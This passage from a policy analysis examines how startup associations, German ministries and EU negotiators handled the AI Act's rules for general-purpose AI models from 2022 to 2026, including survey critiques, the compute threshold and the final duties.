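Allied for Startups argued that the rules would create barriers to entry. It cited a December 2022 survey in which 45 per cent of startups considered their AI system to be general-purpose, and concluded that the planned duties would apply to all of those startups.

The 45 per cent figure comes from Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which the Munich-based appliedAI Initiative published with AI associations from several countries. The KI Bundesverband contributed to it, but the Startup-Verband did not. The researchers surveyed 113 startups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden from mid-October to mid-November 2022. Of these, 112 answered the question about general-purpose AI, so 45 per cent is about 50 companies.

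Those companies answered a question that defined general-purpose systems very broadly. A system counted if it could perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or pattern detection, and if others might use it in different contexts or build it into other systems. A startup with a speech recognition tool could truthfully answer yes without having trained a large model. The fieldwork ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the definition was unrelated to the foundation models that the Parliament wrote into the law the following June.

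So the survey cannot show how many startups the 2023 plans would have burdened. A company that built on GPT-4 would not have counted as the maker of a foundation model under the Parliament's text, and Spain wanted extra duties only for general-purpose systems with very many users. The 45 per cent figure is more relevant to the Council's 2022 text, which covered general-purpose systems as such but left their makers' exact duties undecided.

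Liebl and Klein acknowledged that their sample covered only a share of Europe's AI startups, for which they cited estimates of up to 1,600, and that they had not checked how well respondents understood the law. About a third of the respondents had not looked into the AI Act before the survey. The report is also inconsistent about how many startups were considering moving abroad or ending their AI work. The summary puts the share at 16 per cent, but the main text puts it at around 12 per cent and gives 16 per cent as the share that expected to benefit from the law.

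In a comment printed in the report, Klein called regulating general-purpose AI "a reasonable idea", since most large models came from outside the EU, but objected that the Commission had never assessed the effects of such rules. His criticism was fair, because the Commission's 2021 impact assessment predated the proposals. The KI Bundesverband made the same point in July 2023.

The barriers were real for the few European startups that trained large models, such as Aleph Alpha. Allied for Startups added that if fewer companies develop models, other startups have fewer to build on. This may be true of smaller European suppliers. But documenting a model costs much less than reducing every foreseeable risk, and the federation rejected both duties without distinguishing between them.

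### The overlap with copyright law

The October statement's third objection was to the Parliament's demand for a summary of training data. Allied for Startups called this unworkable because developers would have to summarise "all the data used", and redundant because the EU's Copyright Directive already covered the subject. The first claim is exaggerated, because the Parliament's article required a summary of only the copyrighted material. This could still be a lot of work, since it is often hard to tell who owns the rights to a text from the web.

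DIGITALEUROPE and the KI Bundesverband also pointed to Article 4 of the directive, which allows companies to copy works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has opted out. However, Article 4 does not oblige developers to publish what they used, and a newspaper that has opted out cannot easily find out whether a developer respected the opt-out. Requiring a summary would therefore have added to existing law. The KI Bundesverband proposed limiting the AI Act to a duty to demonstrate compliance with copyright law. Spain's proposal for the lowest tier was already close to this.

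Overlap between EU laws is a more serious problem for companies that apply AI in regulated products, and exempting the makers of foundation models would not have removed it. In the 2022 survey, a healthcare startup developing software to predict dangerous brain pressure expected certification under the EU's medical device rules to cost €300,000 to €400,000 and take about a year, before the AI Act added any requirements. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an interview study from October 2025, found that companies' main obstacle was overlapping EU laws, including those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, rather than the AI Act itself.

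### What downstream startups stood to gain

On 4 October, before the dispute came to a head, two German associations, the BVMW for small and medium-sized businesses and the BVDW for the digital economy, called for an agreement on regulating foundation models. Berlinboxx's *Einigung im AI-Act* (2023) reported that they did not want the law to shift responsibility one-sidedly onto companies further down the value chain, because this would overwhelm many of them.

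In November, the German AI Association described the economic effects of giving downstream companies, many of them small, too little documentation on what a model can do. Those with high-risk products would have to pay for expensive compliance work, where it is possible at all, and carry a liability risk they cannot manage. Some would then decide not to use the technology. Others would prefer a supplier that promises to cover their legal costs, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. European model makers could therefore lose customers if the law required too little documentation from them.

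This reverses Aleph Alpha's argument and is plausible, although the association offered no figures to support it. A binding duty would have given the recruitment startup a legal right to information about the model's weaknesses. Under DIGITALEUROPE's approach, the two companies would have had to settle such matters between themselves. That can work between two large firms, but a startup that buys access to a model on standard terms is in no position to negotiate.

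Even with a duty to inform, rules for model makers could create a new risk for their customers unless the law also specified what happens to a product when the model inside it does not comply. Sina Youn of super.AI, which used GPT-4 to extract information from documents, said in the German AI Association's July paper that her company could only hope OpenAI would comply with the law in time. She asked whether a startup that suspected its supplier of breaking the rules would have to stop using the model, and who would be liable in the meantime. In the worst case, super.AI expected to fall back on its own, possibly weaker models, which would disrupt its hiring plans and its next funding round.

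## The December 2023 deal and what followed

The last trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and ended late on 8 December, after about 37 hours of talks. The Parliament and the Council agreed on binding rules for the makers of foundation models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In his statement *The European AI Act is here!*, Thierry Breton (2023), the responsible EU commissioner, described two tiers, with transparency requirements for all these models and stronger requirements for powerful ones with "systemic impacts" across the single market.

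The deal therefore kept a simpler form of Spain's plan. Two days later, the KI Bundesverband judged that the deal largely followed the Spanish presidency's last proposals and in some respects did not go as far as the Parliament had wanted.

### The rules for GPAI models

Articles 51 to 56 of the final law, Regulation 2024/1689, set out the duties of providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market. All providers have documentation and copyright duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

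A model falls into the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). A provider that crosses the threshold, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also move a model from below the threshold into the upper tier, for instance after a warning from a panel of scientists, based on other measures including the training data and the number of users. Spain had outlined most of this mechanism in October.

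A provider can use a code of practice to show that it meets its duties. Once European standards exist, the law will presume that a provider following them complies. A provider that uses neither must prove its compliance another way, so refusing to sign a code does not remove its duties.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For most other breaches of the AI Act, startups and other small companies face the lower of two such limits, but Article 101, as adopted in 2024, makes no such exception. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, although the fine has to be proportionate.

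### A model below the threshold

Suppose a European startup trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments). The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, was about this size. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

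6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

This is about a twelfth of the threshold. With the same number of parameters, the startup could train on almost 24 trillion tokens before crossing it. The model still counts as general-purpose, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the rough lower limit for language models at 10²³ operations.

The startup must:

- document the model, including its training and test results, and give this documentation to the authorities on request;
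- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-out from AI training;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Unless the Commission moves the model into the upper tier, the startup need not:

- evaluate the model by standardised methods, including red-teaming;
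- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's new supervisory body;
- meet the cybersecurity requirements for the most capable models.

If the startup releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and instructions for use, the first two duties on the upper list also no longer apply. The startup still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption.

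The greatest relief for a company like Aleph Alpha was that the negotiators dropped the duty in the Parliament's Article 28b for every developer to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Jonas Andrulis had called the cost of this duty unpredictable. In the final law, only providers in the upper tier have a comparable duty.

The July 2025 guidelines also settled when fine-tuning a model makes a company its provider, a question that had worried downstream companies. It generally does so only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A startup that fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own data would use one twenty-thousandth of the original computation.

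### The law and the non-paper

The table compares the law with what Germany, France and Italy had asked for three weeks before the deal.

| The governments' demand | The final law | Did they get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate applications, not the technology | Binding duties for GPAI models themselves | No |
| No tiers | Two tiers, with computation as the main criterion | No |
| A compulsory model card | Documentation for authorities and downstream companies, and a public summary of training content | Yes, with further duties |
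| Codes of conduct instead of legal duties | Codes of practice for showing compliance with legal duties | In form only |
| A body that "could" check the model cards | An AI Office that can demand documents and evaluate models | It has more power than they proposed |
| No sanctions at first | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | For one year |
| A role for European standards | Standards that create a presumption of compliance | Yes |

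The governments got a period without fines, but it ended on a fixed date, whereas their own plan required a further political decision to end it. The law requires less public disclosure than they had proposed, because most of the documentation goes to authorities and business customers rather than the public.

The law would help the recruitment startup whose supplier left a known weakness out of its documentation. The startup can now complain to the AI Office, which can demand the documentation and test the model. The Commission can fine the supplier for a first breach. But a supplier below the threshold that discloses the weakness and sells the model anyway has met its duty to inform, as it would have under the governments' plan.

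The law also leaves part of super.AI's earlier question open. The Commission can have a non-compliant model withdrawn from the market, but the law provides no compensation for companies that have built their products on it.

### Reactions in Germany

The Bundestag's digital committee questioned the economics and justice ministries about the deal on 13 December. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the officials did not yet have the full text. Franziska Brantner, state secretary in the economics ministry, nevertheless said the result on foundation models was "very close" to Germany's input. She said the government had never wanted to exclude the models from the law altogether and had only wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones.

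This was a generous account of the non-paper, which had proposed codes of conduct for all foundation models and rejected dividing them into tiers. Brantner also treated the codes of practice as what Germany had asked for, although they were now a way to prove compliance with binding duties.

Reinhard Brandl, a member of the conservative opposition, told Brantner that most of the non-paper had not made it into the deal. Brantner replied that it had made a very noticeable difference compared with the Parliament's and the Council's starting positions. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry also said that the initiative had led to less regulation of models than the Parliament had planned. The deal did regulate models less than that, but Spain's October plan had already limited the duties of smaller model makers to documentation and copyright. Compared with that plan, Brandl's assessment was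 closer to the truth. The non-paper may still have helped to keep the Parliament from getting stricter rules.

Thomas Jarzombek, also from the opposition, called the deal the "worst of both worlds". He said it permitted some biometric recognition of people in public places and burdened foundation models with bureaucracy. He asked whether developers would have to deposit trade secrets such as their data and model weights with the Commission. The final law requires no such deposit, though the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it.

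Brantner disputed the charge of bureaucracy. She welcomed the transparency duties because small companies may be liable for their high-risk products and need information about the model. The KI Bundesverband had argued the same in November. But she said the government viewed the open-source exemption critically. Asked which models exceeded the threshold, she named GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

Brandl also asked who had written the non-paper. Brantner traced it to the economics ministers' meeting in Rome, and Meyer-Cabri said the whole government had agreed on the text. Neither mentioned a company or an association in their answers.

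The startup lobby was less pleased than the government. On 10 December, Allied for Startups, a federation to which the Startup-Verband belonged, published *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023). The federation welcomed the regulatory sandboxes and a place for startups on an advisory forum, which it had requested in June. But it called the duties on training data "unworkable" and expected the rules for GPAI models to raise startups' costs. Its complaint about "last-minute" obligations was weak, since the Parliament had voted for stricter ones in June and the federation had campaigned against them in October.

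The KI Bundesverband welcomed the deal on the same day because it promised legal certainty, but was still sceptical of the computing threshold. It argued that computation was a poor guide to risk because models were becoming smaller and needed less hardware. It considered the number of business users a better criterion, but found the additional criteria too vague for companies to plan with. Board member Robert Kilian said the association would examine how the final text divided the burden between model makers and their customers.

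Andrulis had campaigned against the drafts, but his response to the deal was milder. On 30 January, Clark (2024) reported in *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says* that Andrulis considered earlier drafts "much worse". He still expected compliance costs to weigh heavily on the industry.

By then it was uncertain whether Germany would approve the law. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, had told the committee in December that he would support the process constructively but not uncritically, and that Europe must not become the most tightly regulated market. On 26 January, the KI Bundesverband (2024) expressed surprise at the renewed debate. It objected to parts of the law, especially its definition of AI, but warned that the law's failure could do more damage. With European elections and a new Commission ahead, a delay could leave companies uncertain for months.

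Germany gave way, and the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February, according to Bitkom's *Get Started Guide* (2024). The Parliament approved it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May.

### The Startup-Verband from 2024 to 2026

The Startup-Verband's earliest known statement to the government on the finished law dates from 25 March 2024. The Lobbyregister lists it as a three-page paper for the economics ministry, with a heading about applying the law in a harmonised and practical way in Germany.

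In April the association published *Startups und generative KI* (Hirschfeld, Gilde and colleagues, 2024), a study of startups and generative AI with a Deutsche Telekom incubator as partner and sponsor. It surveyed 306 German startups in January and February, after the deal but before the Parliament's vote. Among those that focused on generative AI, 33 per cent called the AI Act a clear obstacle to innovation and 29 per cent a clear competitive disadvantage. Only 7 per cent emphasised that it creates trust, and 8 per cent that it creates legal certainty.

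These headline figures count only founders who agreed "fully". If those who simply agreed are included, nearly half of these startups thought the law creates trust, and nearly half thought it creates legal certainty. More than 60 per cent saw it as an obstacle to innovation, so the balance was still negative, but much less so than the summary suggests. For their own company, 61 per cent expected more bureaucracy and 47 per cent expected to lose speed and capacity to innovate. Only half said they knew the law's contents well, so the survey measures expectations. It had no separate question about the duties of model makers.

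Hirschfeld and colleagues also mention a criticism from the 2023 dispute, that the law targets the general risks of the technology instead of specific applications, but they decline to enter what they call a past debate. In their outlook, they ask for rules with little bureaucracy for most generative AI companies, especially in their early phase. They add that they do not want to give up regulation in general, but to concentrate it on competition problems and high-risk fields. This position leans towards the German government's view that regulation should focus on applications, but it is too general to show whether the association would have opposed the documentation duties.

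At the Bundestag hearing in May 2024, Nicole Büttner-Thiel, speaking for the association, cited the study's findings on bureaucracy. She asked for a single point of contact for companies. She also wanted as few additional German rules as possible, because most founders aim at the European market from the start. For the sandboxes, she proposed that the officials who give advice should not also check compliance, though both groups could work for the same authority. She argued that a startup would hardly speak openly about its product to somebody looking for mistakes, and that Britain had shown that separating the two roles works.

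These requests concerned AI systems, the part of the law that national authorities supervise. Kilian Groß, a Commission official, said at the same hearing that the AI Office would oversee the large models. The Startup-Verband could therefore do little about the GPAI rules by lobbying in Berlin over the German implementing law.

In February 2025, before the AI Action Summit in Paris, the Startup-Verband drew up a joint declaration with France Digitale and the European Startup Network, according to its *Deutsch-Französische Vision für Europas KI-Führerschaft* (2025). The *Political Declaration for the AI Action Summit* (2025) calls for "robust enforcement of existing rules" in an environment that encourages innovation. The three associations wanted more capital from pension funds and insurers, vouchers to help smaller companies pay for AI, and faster work on technical standards.

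The associations wanted more regulation of the largest suppliers, but did not ask the EU to abolish or postpone the GPAI duties, which were due to begin six months later. They wanted the EU to bring large language models under the Digital Markets Act, make big technology companies share data insights with competitors, and make it easier for cloud customers to switch providers. These demands suited startups that buy models and computing power, and would also have helped European model makers compete with American rivals.

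In September 2025, the German digital ministry (BMDS) presented a draft implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025). The Startup-Verband welcomed the draft's aim of a clear, practical and innovation-friendly framework in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), dated 10 October. The bill was still before parliament in March 2026, when Kilian's *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) commented on it for a committee hearing. In June 2026, the Startup-Verband's register entry still gave its aim as the leanest possible application of the law, harmonised across Europe.

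### The rules in late 2026

The GPAI duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice was published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. All of these companies have the same legal duties, regardless of what they signed.

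The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose the fines in Article 101, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, left this timetable for models in place but postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The recruitment startup thus gained 16 months to comply, and it is in a better starting position because the maker of a new model has to supply documentation more than two years before the startup must meet its own high-risk duties. In 2023,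 by contrast, the three governments had wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave foundation models to codes of conduct.

By September 2024, Aleph Alpha had shifted its focus to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI, including models from other developers. Andrulis told Bloomberg that month that having a European language model was not enough to sustain a company. Weeks earlier, Aleph Alpha had released a model with 7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the one in the example above. The shift came almost a year before the first GPAI duties applied, and Andrulis attributed it to the economics of building models, not to the AI Act.
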